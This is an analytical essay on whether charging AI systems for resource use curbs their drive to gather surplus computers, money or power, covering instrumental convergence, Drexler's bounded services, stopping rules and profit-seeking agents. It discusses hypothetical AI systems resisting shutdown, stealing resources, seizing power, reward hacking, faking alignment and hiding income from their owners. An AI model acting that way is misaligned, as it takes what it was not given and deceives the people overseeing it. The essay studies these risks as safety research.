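# Pricing resource use inside an AI system's objective

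## The claim that cost-charged systems do not take surplus resources

A resource charge lowers an AI system's score by a set amount for each unit of something the system uses, such as an hour of processor time, a kilowatt-hour of electricity or a dollar. Engineers have reason to apply such charges because computing costs money. Some designers also argue that a system built to do a limited job with few resources has no reason to gather money, computers or influence beyond what the job needs, however capable the system becomes. The main source of this claim is Eric Drexler, who wrote about AI at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. It conflicts with an older argument in AI safety that nearly any goal gives a capable system reasons to keep collecting resources.

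Translating a book shows where the two arguments differ. Suppose a publisher gives a long novel to a system that translates better than any human, has access to the internet, and picks whichever plan scores highest. If the score measures only quality, the system does well with ten computers, better with a thousand, which could compare many renderings of every sentence, and very slightly better still with ten million. As long as each extra machine raises the expected quality at all, the top-scoring plan includes it, and the score doesn't distinguish renting the machine from breaking into it. Suppose the publisher then subtracts a fixed amount for every machine-hour. The ten-millionth machine adds almost nothing to the quality but still incurs the full charge, so a plan that includes it scores lower than one that doesn't. The system is as capable as before, but its objective is now the value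 of the result minus the total charge, which is the net-value objective. Machines beyond what the translation needs at that charge are surplus resources.

### Why almost any goal seems to call for more resources

*AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, uses a chess robot to make the older argument. Unless its designers are very careful, the robot will resist attempts to switch it off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. It will do this without malice, because space, time, energy and matter help with almost every goal, and a goal about chess gives no weight to the people who lose them. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), from Omohundro's website, fills in the steps. The robot runs on computing power and would play better with money for chess books and tutors, so it acquires subgoals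 of getting both, and breaking into computers and robbing banks serve those subgoals. It also benefits from getting resources early, because it can then use them for longer and keep rivals from taking them.

Ordinary efficiency increases what a system gets from each unit of a resource, but it does not limit how many units the system takes. Omohundro's chess robot also has a strong motive to make its algorithms more efficient, yet even with more efficient algorithms it would play better with two computers than with one.

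In a historical note to *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), Drexler recalls hearing the same idea in about 1990 from Marvin Minsky, the AI pioneer who chaired his doctoral committee. Minsky remarked that for an infant, learning language is a subgoal of getting a drink of water, and that turning the resources of the universe into computers is a potential subgoal of a machine trying to play perfect chess. A modest goal can thus have an enormous subgoal, though a machine that only had to play well would run out of uses for extra computers much sooner than one that had to play perfectly.

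The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general claim instrumental convergence. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states that certain intermediate aims would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The standard examples are resource acquisition and self-preservation, which Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* made central to the case for worrying about advanced AI. The argument for self-preservation starts from an agent whose final goal "extends some way into the future", a condition that Drexler later relies on heavily.

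How wide the range of goals is remains in dispute. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* supposes that an agent's desires are drawn at random and uses decision theory to work out which choices would then be rational. The paper finds biases toward choices that leave less to chance and toward preserving one's own desires, but Gallow does not put the odds that such an agent seeks resources above even. One reply is that these models leave out the kind of action at issue, in which an agent first improves its position and then exploits it.

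*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models exactly that kind of action mathematically. The model divides the universe into regions, each in some state *s*ᵢ. The agent divides a pool of resources among the regions, and each region's share determines which actions the agent can take there. Its utility is a sum over regions, *U* = *U*₁(*s*₁) + … + *U*ₙ(*s*ₙ), which depends only on the final state of the universe, and it chooses the feasible strategy with the highest total. The agent is "indifferent" to a region when *U*ᵢ is constant, so that every state of that region is equally good. A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions in one region that may tie up resources for a while but uses none of them up and yields something extra, as a solar panel eventually generates more energy than it took to make.

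Three theorems follow. If a cheap lunch exists in a region to which the agent is indifferent, and it is compatible with an optimal strategy, some optimal strategy takes resources from that region. If those resources make possible a better outcome than the best one available without them, every optimal strategy takes some. The last theorem relaxes the assumption of indifference. Even an agent that places some value on the region's state will interfere there if the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose by doing so.

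A toy example illustrates the result. Regions consist of bits, and the agent scores points for bits set to 1, weighted by region. Burning a bit releases one unit of energy, and flipping a bit uses one unit. If one region has a weight of zero and there are enough unflipped bits elsewhere, every optimal strategy burns all of that region's bits or all but one.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares rely on an explicit assumption that resources only widen the agent's options, so "they are never detrimental", and the agent takes them unless its utility function gives it a specific reason to refrain. In their formalism, an unused resource stays in the pool and never enters *U*. A resource charge removes that assumption. Any charge above zero deters the agent from taking useless resources, because taking them now lowers its utility instead of leaving it unchanged. For useful resources, their last theorem implies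 that a disincentive restrains the agent only while it outweighs the gain. How large the charge must be depends on how fast the value of each additional unit falls.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares apply the same logic to people. They argue that we cannot expect a powerful indifferent agent to leave us alone just because asteroids and open space hold far more energy than the Earth. One would have to show that what the agent could take here is not worth the cost of taking it, which they find implausible for a planet so rich in sunlight and biomass. They have in mind costs imposed by the world, to which a designer can add by writing a charge into the objective. They acknowledge that their model is simple, and it describes an agent that literally maximizes utility. It does not show when a particular, limited algorithm would begin to act this way.

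### Drexler's reply

In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an essay in his newsletter AI Prospects, Drexler grants that systems which persistently pursue unbounded goals would favour acquiring resources and preserving themselves, perhaps getting around constraints to do it. But he denies that capable systems must have such goals. His alternative is the AI service, which the glossary of the forum LessWrong defines as a system that "delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time."

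*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives the full argument, which begins with Bostrom's condition about the future. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the current sentence. Making the system more intelligent would improve the translation without expanding the goal. Drexler writes that for a task of limited scope and duration, pursuing longer-term subgoals would bring no net benefit and would waste resources.

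A deadline and a bounded objective are not enough on their own to show that a system won't take surplus resources. A deadline removes motives that depend on later payoffs, so a translation system whose score closes on Friday gains nothing from a data centre that opens next year. But it could still gain from using ten million computers that are available on Thursday. A bounded objective gives no value to anything outside the task, so the rest of the world is in the same position as the zero-weight region in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, which the agent strips of resources whenever they are useful to it. Much of the argument therefore depends on the charges for resource use.

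Drexler argues that optimization tends to reduce risk when objectives are limited in space, time and scope and also assign costs to resource consumption and off-task effects. With bounded objectives, he says, remote and long-term effects contribute no value, so the system does not aim at them, though it may still cause them. He adds that stronger optimization actively reduces unintended effects that matter to people once those effects carry a cost.

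Under a net-value objective, unnecessary machines are a flaw in the plan, and a stronger optimizer is better at finding flaws. A weak one might rent a hundred servers where forty would do because it failed to notice the excess. People often assume the opposite, that a stronger optimizer reaches further and uses more. Drexler writes that well-optimized components of an AI development system will "have no spare time to daydream about world domination." He argues that designing hard for one purpose sacrifices others, just as a race car cannot carry a load of passengers and a bus will never set a land speed record.

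Drexler supports this claim with engineering analogies rather than measurements, and one of his examples is outdated. He wrote in 2019 that an efficient text-translation system would never plan a vehicle's path, but people now translate books with the same general-purpose language models that write software and plan journeys. A developer who counts costs carefully can have good reason to keep abilities that a given task does not need, if one model then serves many kinds of customer. Elsewhere in the same report, Drexler makes a more careful claim that this example does not contradict. He writes that a system trained to serve others might perform unknown tasks, but not tasks that are "both costly and irrelevant to external objectives." This still allows irrelevant activity that uses almost no resources, and useful activity that uses many.

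*Framework for a Hypercapable World* summarizes the argument as "optimization means minimizing—not maximizing—resource consumption". This makes sense if the result is held fixed, so that the system seeks an adequate translation using the fewest resources. A system that only minimized consumption would leave the book untranslated. Minimizing resources for a fixed result is also slightly different from maximizing net value. The first objective has the system stop once the translation is adequate, while the second has it keep improving the text as long as the improvements are worth more than they cost.

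The argument has four premises, and a system could satisfy some of them without the others.

1. The task is bounded: it has a limited purpose, area of effect and duration, after which nothing more counts toward success. Otherwise returns that arrive later can justify almost any cost now.
2. Resource use lowers the score. The charge has to cover whatever the system could really get hold of, including computers that nobody rented to it.
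3. Side effects lower the score too. A plan can be cheap and still do harm. A translator might save a great deal of processor time by copying a rival's unpublished version out of someone's private files.
4. The system really does optimize the charged objective, in use as well as on paper.

Drexler's newsletter essay lists several ways the last premise can fail, including reward hacking (scoring well by means the designers did not intend), changes in circumstances between training and use, and deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training to serve some other goal. He regards these as problems of engineering and governance, not inevitable consequences of capability. He may be right, but the case for restraint then depends on solving them.

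### Charging the builder and charging the running system

Developers can apply a charge while they design or train a system, when deciding which version to keep, or the running system can apply it when choosing its next action.

Drexler writes mainly about development. A developer might compare thousands of candidate translators, scoring each on the quality of its output minus a weighted penalty for memory and computation. A candidate that also includes machinery for planning road trips is penalized for it on every test and translates no better, so it loses to a leaner rival. Drexler extends the point to dangerous plans. A system needs information, a model of the world and computing time to work out a perverse scheme with surprising side effects. If optimization has removed whatever the task does not require, it may also have removed the means of forming such schemes, including ones that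 no safety researcher ever thought of.

Drexler's 2015 report describes a procedure of this type, which he calls distillation. An AI system that can improve other AI systems receives one of them and a measure of improvement. The measure could be "smarter", but if it is "smaller", the improver produces the most compact system it can build that still passes a battery of tests. (MDL, in the report's title, stands for minimum description length.) Storing specific plans for acting on the outside world takes information, and distillation tends to remove that information if the tests do not require it. Even if a plan is hidden inside structures the task needs, Drexler argues, the improver can replace a tangled structure with a fresh, compact one that does the same work: "Needlessly complex structures need not be understood to be discarded." This works only if the improver is itself competent and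 trustworthy. Where there is doubt, Drexler suggests going back to an earlier saved version that showed no problem and distilling from there.

Developing an AI system can consume far more information, computation and time than a typical service uses, so a translator that uses few resources could still come from a process that uses many. Drexler responds that designing a system for a bounded task, with given machines and in an acceptably short time, is itself a bounded task, and so is designing the system that does the designing. The limits then have to hold at every level, because a bound on the translator does not restrict the system that builds it.

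A charge on the running system works differently. If a software agent rents servers for the translator and ranks its possible purchases by net value, the charge directly affects each decision. The translator itself may make no such decisions. Drexler (2018), in the talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, which shares its title with the later report, describes even a superintelligent book translator as a mathematical function from one string of characters to another. Such a function makes no purchases, so any thrift it has came from its development.

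The claim is harder to defend in a mixed case, such as when a developer trains an agent under a resource charge and then gives it a credit card. Drexler stresses the difference between a reinforcement learning algorithm, which adjusts a system according to its scores, and the trained agent that results. The agent need not compute or seek the score. It has whatever habits the scoring produced, and those habits may or may not extend to kinds of spending that never came up in training. Experiments would have to show whether resource charges in training remove off-task capacity at all.

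Developers also choose the weights. Drexler notes that the cost a score assigns to computation need not match the market price and can instead serve to shape the system. A developer could count an hour of processor time at fifty times its rental price, leaving a translation system very little room to do anything but translate. Such a high weight also lowers quality, because at some point the system gives up computation that would have improved the translation. This qualifies Drexler's remark that cost-sensitive objectives are natural conditions for AI services. Competition gives companies a reason to care about costs at roughly the prices they pay, but much less reason to adopt a weight of fifty. If safety requires that weight, somebody has to decide to accept the worse product.

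### Misuse, and the blurred edge of a service

Drexler does not present any of this as a guarantee, and he writes that listing possible control measures does not amount to asserting that any of them is necessary or sufficient. He also says that people can apply strongly optimized systems to bad ends, such as the open-ended exploitation of internet access to maximize wealth. The argument does not cover such a system, because its task has no bound, and Drexler singles out money-maximizers as a particularly difficult problem. Bounded services can also do harm. A translation service that is charged for computing will still translate a fraudster's letters, because the charge does not depend on whether the letters should be sent.

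The other caveat is that Drexler sees no bright line between agents and non-agents, or between safe services and unsafe agents. He warns that several services working together could develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. In the 2018 talk he counts self-driving cars as agents because they plan and act. He also discusses systems for military tactics and strategy, which he still calls services because they work in bounded time with bounded resources. He expects such systems to offer options, leaving the largest decisions to the people in charge. The 2015 report states the underlying difficulty more plainly, describing reasoning from ends to means as a continuum that includes both circuit design and strategic planning.

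Scott Alexander, reviewing the 2019 report in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, finds its central picture persuasive, in which a superintelligent version of Google Translate would still only translate. He is less sure that services will stay on the safe side of the continuum. Developers might find agents easier to train than services, for instance if the best way to produce a broad reasoner is to let it teach itself inside simulated worlds. An AI system may also come to outperform others if it directs its own work, as people do when they decide which books to read, whose advice to seek and which part of a problem to attack first. A translation system that did this would choose its own reference works, and might also choose how many computers to use in consulting them.

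## When a price limits how much a system takes

A translation system that chose its own reference works would also have to decide when to stop consulting them. Suppose the novel contains a quotation with no source given, and the publisher asks the system to find the source. The system searches using rented graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI models, and pays a fixed price per GPU-hour (one chip running for one hour). Each extra hour improves the chance of finding the source.

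Write *r* for the GPU-hours used, *V*(*r*) for the expected value of the result and *p* for the charge per hour. The net-value objective is then

*N*(*r*) = *V*(*r*) − *pr*

The marginal return, *V*′(*r*), is the extra value of one more hour. While it exceeds *p*, another hour raises the score. Once it drops below *p*, another hour lowers the score, so the best place to stop is where

*V*′(*r*) = *p*

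Stopping where the marginal return equals the price works only if the marginal return is falling at that point. In a project whose early hours produce nothing, the marginal return rises at first, and it can equal the price at the worst place to stop.

To put numbers on it, let success be worth *B*, and let the chance of success after *r* hours be 1 − e^(−*kr*), where *k* measures how fast the search makes progress. The marginal return is *Bk* e^(−*kr*), and setting it equal to *p* gives

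*r*\* = (1/*k*) ln(*Bk*/*p*)

If finding the source is worth $100, *k* is 0.1 and a GPU-hour costs $2, the answer is about 16 hours. The first hour adds roughly $9.50 of expected value, the sixteenth about $2.10 and the seventeenth only about $1.90. By stopping time the search has cost $32 and has an 80% chance of success. Nothing forbids the seventeenth hour, which just costs slightly more than it is worth. (A hard cap of 16 hours would stop the search at the same place, and the value of one more hour at that limit, the cap's shadow price, would also be about $2.)

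Now suppose the quotation may still be in copyright, and finding its owner would save the publisher from a $1 million claim. The formula gives about 108 hours, which costs $216 and leaves a 1 in 50,000 chance of failure. The stakes are 10,000 times higher, yet the system uses less than seven times as many hours. The charge limits the hours this well because the returns diminish, and in this example they diminish very fast.

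### How fast returns fall in practice

The exponential curve describes repeated, independent attempts at a single problem. If every attempt has the same chance of success and the system can recognize a right answer, each new attempt shrinks the chance that all of them fail by the same factor. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed this for language models on 128 mathematics problems and on 159 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. Averaged over many problems, however, failure usually fell much more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts. The models solve the easy problems early, and a few very hard ones then account for most of the remaining failures. A system that doesn't know how hard its problem is should expect something like the averaged curve.

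The gain from a larger budget varies from task to task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models released between April 2025 and April 2026 far larger token budgets than usual on seven sets of test tasks. Tokens are the fragments of text that language models read and write. On a software engineering test, going from 16 million tokens to 30 million added 0.3 percentage points. On a broad exam of expert knowledge, going from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added about 12 points. On a set of hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. The UK government's AI Security Institute, where most of that team works, also found in its hacking tests that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

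These shapes give very different answers to the publisher's problem. The table keeps the charge at $2 an hour and changes only the curve.

| How the chance of success grows | Best use if success is worth $100 | Best use if success is worth $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure is e^(−0.1*r*) | 16 hours | 108 hours |
| Chance of failure is 10/(10 + *r*), a power law | 12 hours | about 2,200 hours |
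| Each doubling of hours adds 5 percentage points | about 4 hours | about 36,000 hours |

The first two curves start with the same hourly chance of success and differ only in how quickly it falls. The third can hold only over a limited range, since no success rate exceeds 100%. As the stakes rise, the best number of hours grows with their logarithm for the first curve, roughly with their square root for the second, and in direct proportion for the third. A system that uses few hours when the stakes are low may therefore use many when they are high.

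The price therefore has to be set relative to the stakes. For a given curve, the system's behavior depends only on the ratio of *B* to *p*, so multiplying both by ten changes nothing. To hold the million-dollar search to 16 hours on the exponential curve, the publisher would have to charge $20,000 an hour. Even a markup of the kind Drexler allows has little effect if the score for success is enormous.

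Whatever the curve looks like, a system's best plan never has an expected bill larger than the most that success could be worth, because the system can always score zero by doing nothing. At $2 an hour, this limits expected use to 50 hours for the $100 job and 500,000 hours for the $1 million job. The second limit is too high to be reassuring, since it allows 5,000 chips to run for 100 hours.

Capability has a mixed effect on consumption. With $100 at stake and a $2 charge, a system with *k* below 0.02 makes no attempt, because even its first hour isn't worth the money. At *k* = 0.05 it uses about 18 hours, and at *k* = 1 it needs only about 4. Drexler's expectation that a better-optimized system will use less therefore fits jobs a system can already do well, but not jobs that were previously hopeless. The tests by McFadyen and colleagues show both effects. On four of the six benchmarks they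 analysed, newer models used fewer tokens on the tasks they could solve, and on all six, newer models could solve more tasks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* likewise finds that performance eventually levels off in every period it examined, but that the largest useful budget has grown over time.

Sometimes extra computing stops helping altogether. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) considers a model that answers a question many times and cannot check which answer is right, so it can only return the most common one. The vote usually settles within a few dozen attempts, and if the leading answer is wrong, further attempts make it more certain to win. A system that accounted for this would stop even if computing were free. It might still gain from a better way of checking answers, but would again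 have to decide how many resources to use on that.

### Charging for thinking

Computer scientists have worked for more than half a century on how long a machine should think before it acts, which is one version of this problem. In *Selecting Computations* (2014), Hay, Russell and colleagues trace the idea to 1968, when James Matheson and I. J. Good separately proposed choosing computations by how much they are expected to improve a decision. Good had chess in mind. Around 1990, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea into a working theory and used it to control a program's search for moves in Othello.

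*Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the central quantity, the value of computation, as the expected improvement in the decision from doing a computation and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of the computations involved. In the paper's example, an official must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. Another simulation of the storm is worth running if it might improve the list of cities enough to justify its cost. If no result could change the list, the simulation is not worth running, even if it would teach the official more about tornadoes. When no computation has positive value, the machine stops computing and acts.

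This is the net-value rule, except that the system can check its progress as it works, whereas the GPU-hours formula has it commit to all its hours in advance. Suppose the publisher's system can check continuously and knows that *k* is 0.1. Until it finds the source, each further hour offers an expected gain of about $10 and costs $2, so it keeps going until it succeeds. On average this takes 10 hours, and the expected net value rises from $48 to $80, but about one search in 150 runs past 50 hours. The price here affects whether the search starts but not when it ends.

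A more realistic system would treat failure as evidence that the search is hard. If its estimate of the hourly chance of success falls from 1/10 to 1/(10 + *t*) after *t* hours without success, it should give up after 40 hours when $100 is at stake and after nearly 500,000 hours when $1 million is. The average search still lasts only about 16 hours in the first case and 108 in the second, because most searches succeed early. Average use can therefore look modest even though a few rare searches use thousands of times as much.

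Hay and colleagues prove general versions of these results. The expected number of computations under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information (what it would be worth to know the right answer for certain) divided by the cost of one computation, so the best policy stops with probability one. But the number of computations may have no fixed maximum. In one example, a machine compares an option that succeeds half the time with another that succeeds either one-third or two-thirds of the time. The simulated results can keep cancelling out, leaving the machine as unsure as when it began, so for any limit on deliberation, there is some small chance that the machine should continue past it.

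Other decisions do have a firm limit on the number of simulations. If a machine must choose between an option with known odds and one whose success rate could be anything from 0 to 1, and each simulation costs a fraction *c* of the value of success, the best policy never runs more than 1/(4*c*) − 3 simulations. That limit is 22 when *c* is 0.01 and 247 when *c* is 0.001.

Calculating the value of a computation takes computation too. Looking only one step ahead reduces that work, but Hay and colleagues show that it tends to stop too early, because one piece of evidence is often not enough to change a decision. Lieder and Griffiths avoid this difficulty in *Resource-rational analysis* (2020), their account of human thought. They score a mental strategy by the expected utility of its result minus the opportunity cost of the time and mental resources it uses. People don't have to solve this equation,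 because they have already acquired simple strategies through evolution and learning that roughly satisfy it. One is to accept the first option that is good enough, which is optimal for certain problems when looking further takes time or effort. Similarly, an AI system could acquire habits of using resources sparingly during development and never weigh its resource use while running.

The same theory fits language models fairly well. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) treats each answer a model generates as a box that costs something to open and contains an uncertain reward. If the distribution of rewards is known, the best rule is to keep opening boxes until a reward exceeds a threshold, which is lower when the cost is higher. If the distribution could be anything, no rule is guaranteed to come within a fixed distance of the best one. A stopping rule therefore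 needs some knowledge of the returns curve as well as the price.

It is less clear whether models follow such rules on their own. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) tested them on a game in which one of several boxes holds a prize, and each look inside a box shrinks the final reward by a fixed factor. If each look leaves 90% of the reward, a player should guess as soon as one box is more than 90% likely to hold the prize. Even small models could reason about this trade-off between looking and guessing in the game, but on realistic tasks, models struggled to make such trade-offs without help.

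The case for charging a system for its thinking is well established in theory. Thinking is also the easiest thing to charge for, because the machine uses only its own time and hardware, and whoever runs it can count the steps. Money, other people's computers and influence are harder to count, and the theory doesn't cover machine time that carries no charge.

### Thrift under other objectives

Small changes to the objective can remove the restraint or make the service useless. Suppose the publisher also has an endless archive of scanned letters and values each transcribed page at $3. If the system transcribes one page per GPU-hour, every hour earns $3 and costs $2. The profit per hour never falls, so total use has no limit. If the charge rises above $3, the system does no work, so no price yields a moderate amount of transcription. The task itself has to set the limit by specifying a finite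 number of pages from the archive.

The same thing happens when each job has diminishing returns but the supply of jobs is endless. Sixteen hours per quotation is modest, but a system free to look for new quotations in need of a source would keep adding searches. (If it could also reinvest its fees, it might grow.)

Maximizing success per dollar instead has the opposite fault, because the ratio keeps improving as effort shrinks. The publisher's system spends $40 per expected success if it searches for 16 hours, about $21 for one hour, and very nearly $20 for one minute. The best-scoring system therefore barely searches, and the publisher almost certainly gets no source.

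A fixed cost changes this. If the system must first pay $10 for access to a library catalogue, a very short search wastes the fee, and the best ratio comes at about 8.6 hours. But the value of success appears nowhere in that calculation. With $1 million at stake the system would still search for 8.6 hours and accept a 42% chance of failure. A ratio makes more sense for many small tasks in succession. Lieder and Griffiths describe experiments in which people make a long series of quick visual judgments and try to earn as many points per second as they can. (They tend to gather more evidence than the best strategy would.)

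A third possibility is to require a given success rate and ask for the cheapest way of reaching it. People often describe efficiency this way. With one resource and the exponential curve, a 99% success rate takes about 46 GPU-hours, and 99.99% takes about 92. If 99% is required, the system would use the same 46 GPU-hours whether each cost $2 or $2,000, because it isn't allowed to accept a lower success rate. If it could choose between several resources, prices would affect how much of each it used, but not the success rate it had to reach.

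Each additional nine in the required rate, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, adds 23 hours, and no finite number of hours gives certainty. On the power-law curve, 99% takes 990 hours and 99.99% takes 99,990. A requirement can also exceed what the method can achieve, as when a model can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. In that case, an instruction to reach 99% with as few resources as possible gives the system a reason to look for new resources and no reason to stop trying.

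This form of pricing relates most closely to an old worry about agents with modest goals. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, by the economist Gans (2018), repeats Bostrom's example of an AI that has to make exactly one million paperclips. The AI can never be completely sure that it has counted correctly, so even with this seemingly bounded goal, it may use more and more resources to recount and could eventually use up everything available for a tiny gain in certainty.

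The net-value objective prevents endless checking when the price is high enough for the stakes. Suppose the publisher's system has found a source and is 99.9% sure it is the right one. Removing the remaining doubt is worth at most a thousandth of the prize. For a $100 prize, that is ten cents, or three minutes of GPU time, and for a $1 million prize it is $1,000, or 500 hours. Bostrom's AI values any gain in certainty and ignores the resources used, which amounts to a price of zero.

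A customer may still have good reasons to set a required rate. For example, a bridge designer shouldn't accept even a slightly higher risk of collapse to reduce the computing bill. In such cases the requirement should be finite and achievable, and the system needs a way to report that it has failed.

### Renting, buying and keeping

So far the system has paid only for the hours it uses. An agent with a credit card can also buy things, and it may do so to save money. Suppose a second-hand GPU costs $20 and renting one for 16 hours costs $32. A system that minimizes the cost of the search will buy the GPU and still have it when the search is over.

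Buying the machine may also lead the system to use more machine time. Once the system owns it, another hour costs only electricity, perhaps 20 cents. At that marginal price, the system would continue for about 39 hours under the stopping rule. Expected net value rises from $48 to $70, so a score that counts only dollars spent is higher when the system buys the machine and searches longer.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume that extra resources never hurt. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that acquiring resources in the real world takes time and may provoke a response, and these drawbacks can outweigh the benefit. The $20 machine shows that the drawbacks do not always outweigh it.

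Developers can make the purchase less attractive in several ways. One is to charge $2 for every GPU-hour, whether the system rents the machine or owns it. Buying then adds $20 to the bill and saves nothing. Another is to charge for holding a machine as well as for running it, so that an idle machine would lower the system's score every hour it holds one. Lieder and Griffiths define cost this way, counting the resources a mental strategy blocks without using as well as those it uses.

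A short horizon also helps. If the search must finish within ten hours, a purchased machine can replace at most $20 of rent, and it still needs electricity, so renting is cheaper no matter how many machines the system runs at once. The horizon has to apply to each job separately. If the system were scored on its total costs for the year and had a new quotation to trace every week, a purchased machine would pay for itself within the first two weeks.

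The value the objective gives to leftover machines matters as much. If nothing counts after the deadline, a machine is worthless to the system from then on. If the score includes a $15 credit for the machine's resale value, the net cost of buying drops to $5, and buying beats renting for any search longer than about three hours. If the credit equals the purchase price, holding machines costs nothing. If it exceeds the purchase price, each machine the system buys raises its score, so it has a reason to keep buying.

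These rules sometimes cost the publisher money. A machine worth $15 is an asset, and a system whose score ignores that value will sometimes rent when buying would have been cheaper for everyone. A company that cares only about its accounts will want to count leftovers and spread purchases over many jobs, which gives the system a financial reason to accumulate equipment. That may be acceptable if people approve the purchases and keep control of what the system buys, but the objective alone no longer rules out accumulation.

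### An AI that pays for power

Gans applies the same kind of calculation to an AI that can take resources by force. In his model, people range in strength from 0 to 1, and anyone can seize everything held by someone weaker. An AI that wants resources to make paperclips starts with no strength and must spend resources to gain it. If a person of strength *s* holds *f*(*s*) resources, and reaching strength *y* requires spending *c*(*y*), the AI chooses *y* to maximize what it takes from everyone weaker minus what it spends.

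If the AI stops partway, it stops where *f*(*y*) = *c*′(*y*). This is the earlier stopping rule, with the next person's holdings as the marginal return and the cost of overtaking that person as the price. Suppose everyone has an equal share of a total of 1, and reaching strength *y* costs *y*². The AI then stops at *y* = 1/2, having taken half of the total and spent a quarter of the total to do so. If the cost is only 0.4*y*², overtaking even the strongest person costs less than that person holds, and the AI takes everything. Gans proves that this happens whenever each increase in strength brings in more than it costs. The AI must also take enough from weaker people at each stage to cover the cost of overtaking stronger ones.

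As in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, a cost restrains the AI only where it outweighs the gain. Gans estimates neither, so we can't tell from the model which case resembles the real world. The model also leaves out several things that might restrain such an AI, including a cost for using power and coalitions among the weak. The cost it does include comes from the world, so a developer can't raise it. In the cases that worry Gans, the AI's task is also unbounded, because more resources always mean more paperclips. Gans notes that if the AI had a use for only part of what exists, it would leave the rest.

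The paper's best-known conclusion is more hopeful and rests on a different argument. Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by building specialist AIs with goals of their own, and that gaining power requires a specialist in power. That specialist would be stronger than the paperclip AI and would keep everything for its own purpose. The paperclip AI would end up with no paperclips, so it never builds the specialist. Gans accepts that this reasoning fails if a single AI can grow more powerful while keeping its original goal, in which case the earlier result returns. The paperclip AI holds back because of the danger of losing control to a stronger machine, and it would do the same if its resources were free.

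## Systems that earn income as well as pay costs

The paperclip AI in Gans's model takes resources by force, but an AI system can also get them by selling something. Suppose the publisher lets its quotation-finding system earn money to offset its costs, and scores it on income minus spending. The second-hand GPU is now a good investment. If it cost $20, rents to other firms for $2 an hour and uses 20 cents of electricity an hour, it pays for itself in about 11 hours. After that it adds $1.80 an hour to the score, whether or not the search needs it. Each additional machine does the same until the system runs out of renters.

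The objective is now profit. If *R*(*r*) is the income from using *r* units of a resource and *p* is the charge per unit, profit is

*R*(*r*) − *pr*

An objective of income minus costs looks just like the net-value objective, and the same stopping rule applies. But income has no fixed ceiling, whereas finding a source was worth a fixed sum. The system can also spend its income on more of whatever produced it. And when its task is to have money, it can never have more than the task calls for.

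### How a charge affects growth

Suppose a business with $500 spends everything on inputs, sells the result for 10% more than it paid, and repeats this with the proceeds. After 50 rounds it has 500 × 1.1⁵⁰, or about $58,700. If input prices rise by 5%, each round multiplies the money by 1.1/1.05 instead of 1.1. Growth falls from 10% to about 4.8% a round, and after 50 rounds the business has about $5,100.

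| Rise in input prices | Money after 50 rounds | Rounds needed to reach $58,700 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $58,700 | 50 |
| 1% | $35,700 | about 56 |
| 5% | $5,100 | about 102 |
| 9% | $790 | about 522 |
| 10% | $500 | never |

A 5% rise cuts the total by more than 90%, but the business still reaches the same total in about twice the time. Growth stops only when the price rise matches the return. Above that point, a profit-maximizing system buys nothing and keeps its $500. The charge therefore removes every project that returns less than the charge and slows down the others.

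A charge on purchases slows accumulation only if it takes real money out of the system's account. A developer might instead subtract 5% of each purchase from the system's score and leave its money alone. Reinvesting would still raise the score, because each round adds 10% to the money and subtracts only 5% of the amount spent from the score. After 50 rounds the system's score is about $29,600, but its account holds the full $58,700. Such a charge stops the business once it reaches 10%, but below that level it doesn't slow accumulation.

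Returns in a real business usually fall as it grows, so a charge has more effect. Suppose the return on the last dollar falls to 5% once the business has $10,000 invested, and to 2.5% at $30,000. A 5% rise in prices then limits the investment to $10,000. But the business still earns a profit on that money every round. The system will put the profit into a second trade if it can enter one where returns are still high. Otherwise it will keep the cash, which counts just as much toward its objective.

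The publisher could collect the earnings after every round. A business that starts each round with $500 and earns 10% hands over $50 each time, or $2,500 over 50 rounds, and never has more than $550. This works best if the publisher scores each round separately. A system scored on its total profit over all 50 rounds would score far higher by reinvesting the earnings, so it would have a reason to delay the payments or hide some of the income.

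Drexler's own warning about money concerns an objective that already subtracts costs. He imagines a system driven by reinforcement learning that can read from and write to the internet, and whose objective is to maximize the net flow of money into designated accounts. Such a system could increase the value of a short position, a bet that some price will fall, by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid. Either might cost little compared with the winnings. He also writes that AI systems typically acquire resources by providing value through competitive services, "or disservices such as theft or fraud". Under a profit objective, the two differ only in what they earn and cost. Fraud saves the cost of making a product, so the risk of getting caught has to outweigh that saving to deter it.

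### A year with a vending machine

*Vending-Bench 2* tests profit-seeking by language models. Andon Labs, a company that sets AI agents to run businesses, gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco, and tells it that only its bank balance after one year counts. The model searches the internet for wholesalers, bargains with them by email, moves deliveries from storage to the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on those prices, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or switch the goods, others go out of business, and customers can demand refunds at any time. A simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

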